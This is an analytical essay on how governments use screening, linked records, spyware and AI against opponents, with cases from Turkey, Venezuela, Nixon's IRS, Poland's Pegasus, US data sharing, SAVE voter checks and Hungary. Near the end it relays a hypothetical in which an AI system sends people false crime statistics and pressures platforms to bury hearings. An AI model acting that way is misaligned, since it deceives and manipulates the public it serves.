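American judges have dealt mainly with mass dismissals and layoffs in which the government chose people by length of service or by office. No one has shown that it chose them by their politics. In July 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration go ahead with plans for large layoffs while lawsuits continued. That September Judge William Alsup ruled that the Office of Personnel Management had illegally directed agencies to dismiss around 25,000 recently hired workers. But he did not order the agencies to rehire them, partly because many had found other jobs and partly because he expected the Supreme Court to overrule him.

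### How many loyal people a screen would flag

Suppose a government has 100,000 staff, of whom 2,000 are disloyal, and uses a test that is right 90 percent of the time for both loyal and disloyal staff.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disloyal | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Loyal | 9,800 | 88,200 | 98,000 |
| Total | 11,600 | 88,400 | 100,000 |

The test flags 11,600 people, and 9,800 of them, about five in six, are loyal. The share is this high despite the test's 90 percent accuracy because loyal staff far outnumber disloyal staff.

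In general, if p is the share of staff who are disloyal, s the share of disloyal people whom the test catches and q the share of loyal people whom it clears, then the proportion of flagged people who really are disloyal is

ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

The share of flagged people who are disloyal is here 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098), or about 16 percent. For half of the flagged people to be disloyal, the test would have to clear more than 98 percent of loyal staff.

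By the official count, about 1.5 percent of Turkey's military personnel took part in the coup attempt, which is close to the invented figure of 2 percent. Gülen may have had many more supporters in the ranks, but the state never had a reliable count of them.

The result changes if opponents are common. In Hsieh and colleagues' household data, about a third of adults had signed a petition against Chávez. If a third of the 100,000 staff were opponents, the same test would flag 30,000 opponents and about 6,700 loyal staff, so about four in five flags would be correct.

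If a second test's mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, running it on the 11,600 people flagged by the first would leave 1,620 disloyal people and 980 loyal ones. In practice the signals tend to overlap. An officer whose wife taught at a Gülen school probably sent the children there, and the family may have banked with Bank Asya to pay the fees. The FETÖ-meter could count each of these facts separately, although together they are little better as evidence of disloyalty than any one of them alone.

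A better AI model wouldn't necessarily identify disloyal people more accurately, because nobody knows for certain who is disloyal. A model needs examples to learn from, and the obvious examples are people the government has already dismissed. If the government dismissed them because of their high grades or their relatives, the model will learn to flag more people like them.

### Whether errors deter a leader

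Screening errors hurt a leader who is hunting for a few real conspirators. They remove loyal officials, make enemies of them and their families, and may leave conspirators in place, like the 200 that the test above misses.

A leader who mainly wants obedience can tolerate far more mistakes. Staff see their own risk of being flagged, not the proportion of flagged people who are innocent. In the example, that risk is 10 percent for someone loyal and 90 percent for someone disloyal, so loyalty still makes an employee much safer even though most of the victims are innocent. If the test were right only 60 percent of the time, the risks would be 40 and 60 percent, and an employee would gain much less by obeying. Errors therefore weaken a purge as a means of control only once they are very common.

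This assumes that people can lower their score by behaving differently. Turkish officers could not change their old exam results or a cousin's bank account. A score built on such facts may frighten people, but it gives them little reason to change their behavior, except to cut off friends and relatives who are under suspicion.

Employees also adapt to screening. If they know that software scans their emails, they will praise the president there and complain somewhere else. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means misrepresenting what one wants under social or political pressure. The software would then flag careless and blunt employees but miss serious plotters, who would appear loyal. This might still satisfy a leader who wanted only a quiet workforce.

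But threats don't always produce obedience. Venezuelans had already seen the names of earlier signers online when the third petition opened in November 2003, and Chávez had warned them the month before. Nearly 3.5 million people signed anyway, compared with 2.8 million for the second petition. Most of the measurable punishment came later, so the signers may have underestimated the danger.

The Turkish authorities reviewed the cases of people whose phones had connected to ByLock by accident, but they blamed Gülen's movement for the mistakes and kept using the ByLock evidence.

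### Whether lost expertise limits purges

Purges can remove some of a government's most capable people. Of the ten Turkish officers whom Turkut and Yıldız interviewed, one had graduated at the top of his class at the naval academy, several had postgraduate degrees from abroad, and others had served at NATO or as military attachés. The sample is small and selected, but the scorecard added points for these achievements, so the navy probably lost a disproportionate share of its best-trained officers.

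Hsieh and colleagues offer a back-of-the-envelope estimate that the cost in Venezuela was about 3.4 percent of national output. They assume that workers and employers share equally in the value of a good match between person and job, so the total loss is twice the 5 percent fall in earnings. They then multiply that loss by the third of workers who had signed. The assumption of equal shares comes from research on Denmark and the United States. The estimate covers the whole economy, so it does not show how much worse the government itself worked.

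The damage from the purges didn't stop either government. Turkey's defence minister said in April 2021 that the armed forces had dismissed 21,650 officers since the coup attempt and were processing 3,157 more. Chávez dismissed about 18,000 employees of the state oil company after a strike in 2002–03, including many of its engineers and managers, and won re-election in 2006. Rising oil prices helped to make up for the damage. He also left most of the signers who worked in the public sector in their jobs.

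A foreign threat is more likely to make a leader consider how much a purge weakens the military. Stalin removed more than 30,000 officers from the Soviet armed forces in 1937 and 1938, and by 1940, with war spreading across Europe, the army had reinstated about a third of them. One was Konstantin Rokossovsky, who had spent more than two years in prison and later commanded one of the army groups that encircled the Germans at Stalingrad.

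## Turning tax, intelligence and police data against rivals

A purge affects only people who work for the government. To weaken opposition politicians, donors and campaign groups, a leader can search state records for offences they have committed, then enforce valid laws against them but not against supporters who broke the same laws. This selective enforcement is hard to challenge case by case, because the people it targets may well have broken the law.

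### How accurate cases can be unfair

Officials first link records such as tax returns, property deeds and benefit claims. They then search the linked records for violations by people they have already chosen to target, and open a case on each violation they find.

Suppose 1,000 opponents and 1,000 allies of a president file tax returns, and 30 percent of each group make an error.

| Whom the tax agency checks | Cases against opponents | Cases against allies |
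|---|---|---|
| Only the 1,000 opponents | 300 | 0 |
| 1,000 people at random from both groups | About 150 | About 150 |
| All 2,000 people | 300 | 300 |

If the agency checks only the opponents' returns, it opens 300 accurate cases against them and none against allies. A judge who examines any one of these cases will find a real error. The unfairness shows up only in a comparison with the allies, whose returns nobody checked.

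Linking databases lets officials check each person against more rules. Suppose 5 percent of people break any given rule, and breaking one doesn't change the odds of breaking another. Checking one rule would then catch 5 percent of opponents, checking ten would catch 40 percent, and checking 50 would catch 92 percent. AI could make these searches cheaper, especially in contracts, emails and other documents that older software cannot interpret. But targeting rivals doesn't require AI. Governments have matched names and identity numbers by computer for decades, and Richard Nixon's staff worked from typed lists.

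### Nixon's tax audits

In May 1971 President Nixon told aides that the next head of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, should "go after our enemies and not go after our friends". He chose Johnnie Walters. In September 1972 the White House counsel, John Dean, gave Walters a list of hundreds of staff and supporters of George McGovern, Nixon's opponent in that year's election, and asked him to investigate them. Walters took the list to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Walters locked it in his safe and the following year gave it to congressional investigators, who found no evidence that the IRS had audited anyone because of it.

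In 1969, partly under pressure from the White House, the IRS set up a secret unit, later called the Special Service Staff, to look into the taxes of activist groups. The FBI supplied many of the names. The unit chose its targets for their politics rather than for any sign that they had underpaid, and it had files on more than 11,000 people and organisations by the time a new commissioner closed it in 1973.

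Neither effort involved AI. In 1974 the House Judiciary Committee included Nixon's attempts to obtain tax information and to direct audits in its second article of impeachment.

### What Congress restricted

Until 1976 presidents could decide by executive order which officials saw tax returns. Congress took that power away and added other limits over the next two decades.

| Law | Main limit | What it leaves open |
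|---|---|---|
| Privacy Act, 1974 | Agencies need a person's consent to share their records, unless an exception applies. They may not keep records of protest and other protected speech. | An agency can share records for a "routine use" that it defines itself in a public notice. Law enforcement may keep records of political activity if they are relevant to its work. |
| Tax Reform Act, 1976 | Tax information is confidential unless the law lists an exception. A president who wants someone's return must sign the request personally. | The president can still ask. Other agencies can get some tax information for criminal investigations. |
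| Computer Matching Act, 1988 | Agencies need a written agreement before they match databases to check who qualifies for benefits. | Many tax and law enforcement matches are exempt. |
| IRS reform law, 1998 | The president, the vice president, their staff and most cabinet members may not ask the IRS to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. IRS employees must report such requests. | The ban does not cover the attorney general, and arguably does not cover a request about a whole category of taxpayers. |

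These laws do little about a politically biased search that begins within the tax agency. Between 2010 and 2012, IRS staff used a list of keywords, without AI, to pick out groups with "Tea Party" and other conservative terms in their names, and held up their applications for tax-exempt status. The agency later apologised. Its inspector general found in 2017 that staff had also picked out groups by left-wing terms. The Justice Department found bad management but no crime.

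### Pegasus in Poland

Intelligence agencies can obtain records that no government database holds. Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, can copy a phone's messages and files and switch on its microphone and camera. Poland's Law and Justice (PiS) government bought it in 2017 for the Central Anti-Corruption Bureau. According to official figures in TVN24's *Prosecutor General*, the authorities used Pegasus on 578 people between 2017 and 2022, including 162 in 2021, the peak year.

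One of them was Krzysztof Brejza, who ran the main opposition party's 2019 election campaign. State television published some of his messages, and a court later ordered it to apologise. The surveillance also covered the wife and daughter of Donald Tusk, now prime minister, according to Notes From Poland's *Israeli producer had access to data harvested by Poland using Pegasus spyware* (2026).

PiS says it needed Pegasus to fight crime and used it only with court approval. Mariusz Kamiński, the minister who oversaw the security services, told reporters that experienced judges could check and refuse any request, according to Radio Lublin (2024). The Tusk government's own justice ministry told parliament early in the investigation that a court had approved every known use in advance.

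That defence holds only if the judges had accurate information. Magdalena Sroka, who chaired a parliamentary inquiry, told legislators on 1 December 2026 that the applications contained manipulated facts. Rzeczpospolita's *Komisja śledcza wskazała, kto ponosi polityczną odpowiedzialność za Pegasusa* (2026) reports that the inquiry found no grounds for using Pegasus on Brejza, or on a judge, a prosecutor or a former mayor of Sopot. If so, these cases were worse than the 300 accurate tax cases in the example, because they were not justified even when considered individually.

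In October the inquiry adopted its final report, which found that buying Pegasus and using it against the government's opponents were both illegal, according to Gazeta.pl's *Komisja przyjęła raport końcowy ws. Pegasusa* (2026). The report is 700 pages long and draws on 77 witnesses, but naTemat's *Raport o Pegasusie i co dalej?* notes that PiS politicians call it political revenge. Most of the inquiry's members came from parties that were in opposition during the surveillance, so court verdicts will be better evidence than its report.

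Prosecutors are running three investigations, with 44 recognised victims and nine suspects, including former heads of the anti-corruption bureau, the domestic security agency, military counterintelligence and the police. Some of the charges have little to do with political targeting. In February 2026, for example, prosecutors accused two former agency heads of allowing Pegasus to operate without the required security accreditation, according to the prosecution service's news page (Prokuratura Krajowa, *Aktualności Prokuratury Krajowej*, 2026).

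In early December, prosecutors expected to charge the former justice minister Zbigniew Ziobro and Bogdan Święczkowski, the suspended president of the Constitutional Tribunal, according to *Polonya'da Pegasus soruşturmasında Ziobro ve Swieczkowski'ye suçlama bekleniyor* (Haberler, 2026). Święczkowski was a senior prosecutor in 2017, when the police doubted that Polish law allowed spyware such as Pegasus, and he wrote an opinion saying that it did. *Pegasus scandal in Poland* (Monroy, 2026) reports that Ziobro fled to Hungary and then, after Orbán's defeat, to the United States, and that Poland has requested his extradition.

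The 44 recognised victims are less than 8 percent of the 578 targets, so the official numbers don't establish that most of the surveillance was political. But prosecutors expect to bring more charges.

The Polish government also lacked full control of the system. A government analysis found that NSO alone controlled the server that infected phones, and that the anti-corruption bureau lacked passwords for many administrator accounts (Smalley, 2026, *Spyware manufacturer had access to data harvested by former Polish government*). NSO could also have read the stolen data, but the justice minister has not said whether it did. A complete audit of who was spied on might therefore depend on a foreign company's records.

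Investigators have not reported any use of AI in the Polish surveillance. A language model could now summarise the contents of a stolen phone in minutes, which would let an agency watch more people with the same staff.

### Joining up US government records

On 20 March 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to remove "information silos". The order required agency heads to give full access to unclassified records to officials whom they or the president designated, and to make it easier for agencies to share and combine data. It also sought data from state programmes that receive federal money.

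The stated purpose was to stop waste and fraud. Government auditors estimated in 2024 that fraud costs the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year. Linking records can help, because an agency without access to death records may keep paying people who have died. In one trial, the Treasury checked payments against the full federal list of deaths and prevented or recovered more than $31 million in five months. But the trial only checked payments against death records, so it is much weaker support for letting selected officials search through all government records.

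#### Tax data for immigration officers

The best-documented use of shared tax data concerned immigrants, not the president's rivals. In April 2025 the IRS agreed to help ICE, the deportation agency, find people under criminal investigation. The law allows the IRS to disclose an address for such an investigation if the request includes the taxpayer's name and address, but only to officials "personally and directly engaged" in the case.

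ICE asked for the latest addresses of about 1.28 million people. The IRS sent 47,289 addresses to a single ICE employee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026). In 42,695 cases, the IRS matched only the name and taxpayer number, without comparing addresses. ICE's address field only had to contain something that could be a postal code, and some entries read "Unknown Address".

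The IRS estimated that fewer than 5 percent of the disclosures, or under 2,400, involved an incomplete address. Fortune (2026) reported that a judge nonetheless found the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times, because it had released all of those addresses without checking that ICE had supplied a proper one. The matching was simple database work, with no reported use of AI, but because it was automated, one missing check affected tens of thousands of people.

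Courts have treated the agreement and the way the IRS carried it out differently:

- In February 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to block the agreement. It held that the law probably allows the IRS to disclose addresses, even in large numbers, if each request meets the requirements.
- On 8 September the same court kept in place an order against the procedure that the IRS had actually used. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* reports that the judges called one government argument "weak sauce" and warned officials that wilful disclosure could be a crime.
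- A judge in Massachusetts separately barred ICE from using the addresses it had already received. At a hearing on the government's appeal in October, judges suggested that its reading of the law could expose nearly anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

These rulings protect rivals only partly. An investigator looking into a named opponent could still request the opponent's address through the proper channel, but would normally need a judge's order to see the income and deductions the opponent reported to the IRS.

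#### Contractors' platforms

The IRS's criminal division has used a Palantir platform to combine and analyse sensitive databases since 2018, under presidents of both parties. The IRS has paid the company more than $130 million, according to The Intercept (2026). 404 Media's *Here is the Contract for Palantir’s Super API for the IRS* reports that Palantir is also building an interface that could give any application the agency chooses access to IRS data.

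Another Palantir project, a pilot called SNAP, uses AI to pick the most valuable cases for audit, FindLaw reports. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram says the IRS now uses more than 100 systems and 700 methods to choose cases, and that it is unclear whether the agency is going ahead with Palantir's tool. GAO, Congress's auditor, counted 126 active IRS uses of AI, most of them still in development.

Choosing cases with one system instead of 700 methods could make tax enforcement more consistent and easier to review. It would also let whoever sets the system's criteria bias many tax audits at once.

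In *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection*, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) suggests improving such models with the results of past audits. This is sensible when those audits were fair. But in the example above, a model that treated unchecked returns as correct would learn that 30 percent of opponents make errors and that allies never do.

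#### The criminal division and left-wing groups

In September 2025, after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, Trump directed the IRS to ensure that tax-exempt groups were not financing political violence. The next month the Wall Street Journal reported that his administration planned to put allies in charge of the IRS's criminal division and reduce the role of the agency's lawyers, which would make it easier to investigate left-leaning groups.

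In June 2026, *IRS Criminal Investigation refocuses on priorities* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the division was returning to traditional tax crime after a year in which immigration enforcement had taken up its time. But on 17 November the New York Times revealed that the IRS had opened at least four criminal investigations as part of the crackdown on left-wing groups. The memo the newspaper saw did not name the subjects, and the newspaper did not know whether the cases were still open, according to Political Wire's *IRS Opens Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (2026).

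A group that paid for violence should be investigated whatever its politics. Whether these investigations are selective depends on what evidence prompted them and whether the IRS looks for the same offences among right-wing groups. The presidential directive named no particular taxpayer, so it may fall outside the 1998 ban on White House audit requests. There is no public evidence that AI or Palantir's software picked the groups.

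Williamson and Chen (2026) report in *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS* that the IRS also lost a quarter of its workforce in 2025 and has become less able to enforce the tax code. Its chief executive insists that it has enough staff. When there are fewer ordinary audits, a handful of politically chosen cases makes up a larger share of enforcement.

#### Mortgage records

Cases built on mortgage records are closer to the worked example. In 2025 Bill Pulte, head of the federal housing finance regulator, accused several people who had clashed with Trump of misstatements in their mortgage paperwork and referred them to the Justice Department. They included Letitia James, the New York attorney general who had won a civil fraud case against Trump, and Senator Adam Schiff. Both deny wrongdoing. Pulte said nobody was above the law. ProPublica then reported that three members of Trump's cabinet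 also had mortgages on more than one "primary residence", which is sometimes legal.

The Justice Department charged James in October 2025, but a judge threw out the case the next month because the prosecutor's appointment was unlawful. Two grand juries then refused to re-indict her. Pulte's accusations did not need AI, since property and mortgage records are easy to look up by name.

### Perfect enforcement

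Rozenshtein thinks AI could lead to "perfect enforcement", in which the government detects and punishes every violation. No agency today can enforce all of its rules, so officials decide which cases to pursue, and the Supreme Court has usually refused to review decisions not to act, citing agencies' limited resources. If AI could find every violation and start every case, that justification would disappear. A president could then say that the constitutional duty to see that laws are "faithfully executed" allows or even requires total enforcement.

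In his example, a Homeland Security system identifies everyone who has overstayed a visa and generates an order for each, which officers carry out without using their own judgement. He thinks this might survive a constitutional challenge. The system could satisfy equal protection by treating identical violations identically, and due process by making fewer mistakes than people do. Punishment would still become much harsher than legislators intended, because they set high penalties on the assumption that officials would ignore most minor offences.

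His claim that a president could choose total enforcement is better supported than his claim that the law might require it. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to let two states sue for more immigration arrests, citing the president's constitutional discretion as well as limited resources.

Enforcement also takes more than finding violations. Each visa case may need an arrest, a detention bed and a hearing, and more than three million cases were already waiting in US immigration courts in 2025. AI could find far more cases than the immigration system could handle, so officials would still have to choose which ones to pursue.

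Thomas (2024) suggests that a state may have a moral duty to leave some violations unpunished, even when the law is just and the state has the resources to punish them all. Strong enough reasons could override that duty.

A leader who wants to hurt rivals would do better to detect every error but punish selectively. Perfect enforcement would gain him little, because in the worked example it produces 300 cases against allies as well as 300 against opponents, and the allies would complain loudly. With selective punishment, the government would know about all 600 errors, prosecute the 300 opponents and keep the files on the 300 allies. It could then threaten any ally who became disloyal, much as Montesinos did with his tapes in Peru.

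### Why selective prosecution is hard to prove

US courts accept that the Constitution forbids prosecuting people for their political views. But they presume that prosecutors act properly, so a defendant must prove both that the government did not prosecute similar offenders who belonged to a different group or held different views, and that it meant to discriminate.

In *Wayte v. United States* (1985), the government prosecuted a man who had publicly refused to register for the military draft. Hundreds of thousands of others had also failed to register, but the government mostly pursued those who announced their refusal or whom others reported. The Supreme Court upheld the prosecution, holding that Wayte had to show that officials chose this policy because it would fall mainly on vocal protesters, not just that they knew it would.

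*United States v. Armstrong* (1996) made it harder to get the evidence needed to prove selective prosecution. The defendants, who were Black, showed that the accused was Black in all 24 crack cocaine cases the local federal defender's office had closed the previous year. The Supreme Court said this did not entitle them to see prosecutors' files, because they had not identified anyone of another race whom the government could have prosecuted but didn't. Defendants therefore need some evidence of discrimination before a court will order prosecutors to disclose more.

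Any one of the 300 opponents in the example would be in an even weaker position. They would have to point to an ally who made the same error and escaped, but nobody checked the allies' returns. Tax confidentiality, which Congress strengthened to prevent political abuse, also stops the opponent from seeing them.

### Would logs or random selection help?

An audit log shows who searched for whom, so it can reveal a pattern that isn't visible in any single case. Suppose opponents and allies are equally numerous, and a log records 20 searches, all of opponents. If officials had picked people at random, the chance of this would be about one in a million. The IRS could count the 42,695 disclosures to ICE only because it could reconstruct how it had matched them.

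But someone outside the leader's control has to be able to read the log. Under the *Armstrong* rule, a court might refuse to order its release to a defendant who didn't already have evidence of bias. Officials could also choose the names on paper and enter them as an ordinary list of cases, or look for a neutral-sounding criterion that mostly catches opponents, such as giving money to groups that organise protests.

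Random selection prevents this kind of targeting if nobody can alter the draw or add names to it. In the worked example, 1,000 random checks find the same 300 errors as 1,000 checks of opponents, but in practice random selection usually finds fewer violations than searching where officials expect problems. An agency could instead choose most cases by risk and keep a random sample for comparison. It could also use that sample to check whether one group makes more errors than others. If so, a higher number of cases against that group need not be a sign of bias.

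The IRS audits a small random sample of taxpayers to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. In 2022 the New York Times reported that the IRS had audited both James Comey and Andrew McCabe, former FBI leaders whom Trump regarded as enemies, under this unusually intrusive program. The IRS had picked only about 5,000 of some 153 million returns for 2017, the tax year for which it audited Comey, so the selection of both men looked suspicious. The Treasury's inspector general for taxes examined how the agency had drawn its samples and found that the selection was random.

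## Using government AI for a leader's private or party ends

A leader can also gain from government data and software without opening a case against anyone, for instance by using them to win votes. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, and ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), call this the misuse of administrative resources. Their *Joint Guidelines for Preventing and Responding to the Misuse of Administrative Resources* (2016) define these resources broadly, as the staff, money, facilities and "other immaterial resources" that officeholders control. That would cover a mailing list or an AI system. Misuse means gaining an "undue advantage" from an official position in order to influence an election.

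The guidelines are not binding. The two bodies admit that many politicians and civil servants, even in long-established democracies, see the practice as normal. They also accept that a government has to keep working during a campaign, so opening a hospital on time isn't misuse, even though it helps the party in power.

### Three tests

Three questions help to separate misuse of a state AI system from ordinary government work:

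- **Did a law or contract authorise this purpose?** Officials should be able to point to a rule that named the purpose before they began.
- **Who benefits?** Almost anything a government does well helps its leader a little. The question is whether the public would still gain if nobody knew which party was responsible.
- **Would a successor from another party receive the same service?** If officials would refuse to do the same for the next leader, they are serving a person or a party and not the office.

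Purely private uses are the easiest to judge. In 2021 an English court found that agents of Dubai's ruler, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, had used the spyware Pegasus to hack the phones of his former wife, Princess Haya, and her lawyers during a court case about the couple's children. He denied knowing about the hacking. Sheikh Mohammed is not an elected leader, and the case was not about AI, but the hacking was clearly improper. States buy Pegasus to investigate crime and terrorism, and no other parent in a custody case could have asked the government to hack the other side.

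### Hungary's vaccine mailing list

In December 2020, Hungary's government opened a website where people could register for a Covid-19 vaccine by giving an email address and a phone number. They could also agree to further contact. Human Rights Watch's *Trapped in a Web* (2022) reviews 16 emails that the government sent to this list in 2021, of which 14 were about vaccination.

The emails became political in January 2022, three months before a parliamentary election. One on 8 January listed tax cuts and a higher minimum wage. Another, on 24 February, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, claimed that the opposition wanted to send Hungarian soldiers there, which Human Rights Watch calls a misrepresentation. In late March the government asked recipients to support its position in a referendum held on the same day as the election.

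Other public bodies also sent out political messages. The tax authority sent a letter from Viktor Orbán to families who had applied for a tax benefit, and the letter criticised an earlier government led by one of his opponents. Two days before the vote, the Chamber of Agriculture, which some businesses have to join, emailed a message from Orbán that repeated his party's campaign themes.

The government replied that when people registered for the vaccine, they agreed to be contacted. Századvég, a think tank close to Orbán's government, said Human Rights Watch was among the critics whose statements about the rule of law are often more political than professional. The data protection authority fully examined only one complaint about the tax letter and found no breach of the law in that case.

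The government's best defence is that people consented, but this covers only the vaccine list. Even for that list, several people told Human Rights Watch they felt they had no real choice, and agreeing to hear from a vaccination service does not mean agreeing to receive campaign messages.

The researchers interviewed only nine people whose data had been misused, and could not tell how common the unwanted calls from Orbán's party, Fidesz, were or prove where the party got the phone numbers. They did not claim the messages decided the election. The emails are firmer evidence because nobody disputes that the government sent them.

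Fidesz benefited, and the people on the vaccine list had given their details for another purpose. It is harder to say whether the practice fails the successor test, because Péter Magyar's government could have sent its own letters through the same offices after it won in 2026. In that sense, the service was open to any party that won power. But a practice can pass the successor test and still be unfair if every government abuses it in turn. The opposition could not use the service during the 2022 campaign, and the guidelines call for fair access for all parties during the election itself.

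None of this needed AI, but a language model could now write a different letter to each parent, farmer or pensioner, using the state's data on them.

### Checking voter rolls for noncitizens

Noncitizens may not vote in US federal elections, and federal law requires states to keep their voter rolls accurate. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs a database service called SAVE, which states have used to check voters' citizenship since 2005. Congress ordered such a system in 1986, mainly to check immigrants' eligibility for benefits. Until 2025, officials had to look people up one at a time and supply an immigration number, which most native-born citizens don't have.

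In May 2025 DHS linked SAVE to Social Security records, which cover most Americans, and let states check whole voter rolls at once. According to the Department of Justice's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (2026), a check now works like this:

1. A state official uploads a spreadsheet of names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers.
2. SAVE compares each entry with the Social Security records to see whether the person is a citizen and still alive.
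3. If the records match but do not confirm a living citizen, and an immigration number is available, SAVE searches 16 other federal systems.
4. If those don't confirm citizenship either, an analyst searches by hand.
5. If DHS still cannot confirm it, the state asks the voter for proof.

This is data linkage of a conventional kind, and it doesn't require AI.

#### How often it is wrong

The main weakness is out-of-date records. Immigrants who become citizens do not have to report the change to the Social Security Administration until they need a new card or claim a benefit, so its files may still list them as foreigners. Errors therefore mostly affect naturalised citizens.

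There appears to be no national error rate for SAVE's flags. The Department of Justice reported that the new SAVE had confirmed more than 65 million voters in 26 states as citizens and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, or about one in 2,300. That figure does not measure how many of the flags were correct.

Texas provides better evidence. The state checked more than 18 million voters and in October 2025 announced a list of 2,724 potential noncitizens. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that hundreds of people on the list had registered through the state's driving licence agency, which asks for proof of citizenship and keeps copies. In July 2026 the state told counties to reinstate anyone they had removed despite such proof (Contreras, *Texas finds some registered voters wrongly flagged as noncitizens*, 2026).

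By September, Texas had confirmed that nearly 600 flagged voters were citizens and referred 117 others for investigation, according to Contreras's *Texas officials announce charges, investigations related to noncitizen voting* (2026). If the 600 all came from the original list, more than a fifth of the flags were wrong. The share could be higher, since some citizens may never have answered the letter asking for proof of citizenship. Wrong flags affected only about one Texas voter in 30,000, but an official who treats a flag as evidence of fraud would be wrong at least one time in five.

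#### The case for the checks

The government argues that illegal votes damage elections and public confidence in them. It also says that SAVE removes nobody from the rolls, because it only shows states whether federal records confirm a person's citizenship. Five states sued in 2024 and 2025 because the old system could not resolve most of their queries. The new system settles most cases without involving the voter.

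The checks have found few apparent illegal votes. Declare's *Texas, Arizona Officials Release New Findings about Noncitizen Voters* (2026) counts 125 cases that officials identified or referred for investigation in Texas and Arizona's Maricopa County, among more than 20 million registered voters. Louisiana found 79 likely noncitizens who had voted since the 1980s, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025). Either a few illegal votes or the wrongful removal of a few citizens could decide a very close local race.

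A party can also gain from the flags before anyone checks them. The Brennan Center, which opposes the overhaul, warns in *Watch Out for False Voter Fraud Claims Fueled by SAVE Program* (Singh, 2026) that officials may present raw results as proof of fraud.

#### Court rulings before the 2026 election

In June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the new SAVE for violating the Privacy Act and the Social Security Act. DHS's own privacy reviews had described the system as "not in compliance" and warned that poor data could "cause incomplete or false results". She ruled that the law required the two agencies to publish notices before running the system, but they had run it for about five months before doing so.

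An appeals court voted two to one to leave her order in place. In late September the Supreme Court suspended it. The vote was six to three, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*. The majority said the order kept the government from helping states with inquiries about individual voters, which are legal right up to an election. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the majority had not considered the harm to recently naturalised citizens, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026).

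The ruling probably had little effect on the November vote. Federal law bars states from systematically removing voters within 90 days of a federal election. The government says this ban doesn't protect people who were never eligible, and appeals courts disagree with each other on this point. Five weeks before the election, News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026) reported that the search for noncitizens had produced no purges large enough to matter.

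In August the Supreme Court had also let the government go ahead with Trump's order to send each state a list of its adult citizens. States don't have to use the lists, but the order also directs the attorney general to prioritize investigating officials who issue ballots to ineligible voters. A cautious county clerk may therefore feel safer trusting the list than a voter who claims to be a citizen.

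SAVE's main weakness is that the courts have yet to settle whether the law authorises it. It is harder to show that SAVE serves one party, because any state can ask to use it and a Democratic president would inherit the same system. Partisan use would be easier to show if DHS checked only closely contested states or searched for names supplied by the president's campaign.

### AI-made posts from official accounts

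In March 2025 the White House posted on X an AI-made cartoon, in the style of Studio Ghibli, of a real woman crying as an immigration officer handcuffed her. In January 2026 it posted an altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer whom federal agents had arrested after a protest in a Minnesota church. Levy Armstrong looked calm in the original, which the homeland security secretary had already published. In the White House version she was sobbing, and the picture was not labeled as altered. A White House press official responded that "the memes will continue".

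The cartoon is crude, but few people would mistake it for a photograph. The altered picture is worse because it looks like a record of a real event, and it humiliated a government critic who was facing criminal charges. The public learned nothing from it that the original did not show. The successor test again helps little, because a later president will inherit the account and could post similar pictures.

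MIT Technology Review reported in January 2026 that DHS had licences for video generators from Google and Adobe, but could not establish which of the department's posts staff had made with them. There seems to be no reliable count of AI-made political posts by governments.

### How much may a government say?

Government communication is hard to judge because the same message can both inform people and help the leader. In 2020 the US Treasury printed Trump's name on Covid relief cheques. Joe Biden left his name off the cheques in 2021 but, like Trump, sent recipients a signed letter about the payments. Hungary's email about the minimum wage was also useful to people who earned it, unlike the attack on the opposition.

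The Venice Commission and OSCE/ODIHR suggest banning major announcements during a campaign if they aim to make a party look good, with an exception for emergencies. Such a ban helps only near an election, and somebody still has to judge what an announcement aims to do.

Rozenshtein argues that US constitutional law sets no limit on the volume of government speech. The First Amendment protects private speech from the government, but the Supreme Court has held that it doesn't restrict what the government itself says. Staff and money used to limit how many messages a government could send, but AI makes each additional message almost free.

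One hypothetical scenario involves a presidential scandal in 2027. An AI system sends a worried parent in Ohio false crime statistics and tells a law student next door that the investigation is a partisan witch hunt. It also persuades social media companies to show fewer posts about the congressional hearings, and publishes so much that critics cannot compete.

Rozenshtein is probably right about volume, but other laws cover parts of his scenario. Congress bars agencies from spending money on unauthorised "publicity or propaganda", which its auditor, GAO, reads as covering purely partisan material and messages that hide their government source. In 2015 GAO found that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken this rule with a social media campaign that spread its message through supporters' accounts. The Hatch Act also restricts campaigning by federal employees. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024),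 the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing disfavoured views, though they may try to persuade them.

These limits are weakest against the president. GAO cannot punish anyone, and the Hatch Act exempts the president and vice president. A cap on the volume of government messages would be a poor remedy, because a hurricane warning should reach as many people as possible, as often as necessary.

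### How a system drifts from its purpose

Officials may be able to use an existing system to serve a party, because the rules on its use are often loose. The law behind SAVE requires DHS to answer citizenship queries "for any purpose authorized by law". A contract for "public engagement" could similarly cover both vaccine reminders and praise for the prime minister. A supplier's terms may forbid campaigning, but the supplier won't necessarily see what officials ask the system to do.

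Shared accounts make it hard to tell who is responsible for a post. In February 2026 Trump's social media account posted a video that showed Barack and Michelle Obama as apes. The White House first defended the video, then deleted it and blamed an employee, a claim outsiders had no way to check.

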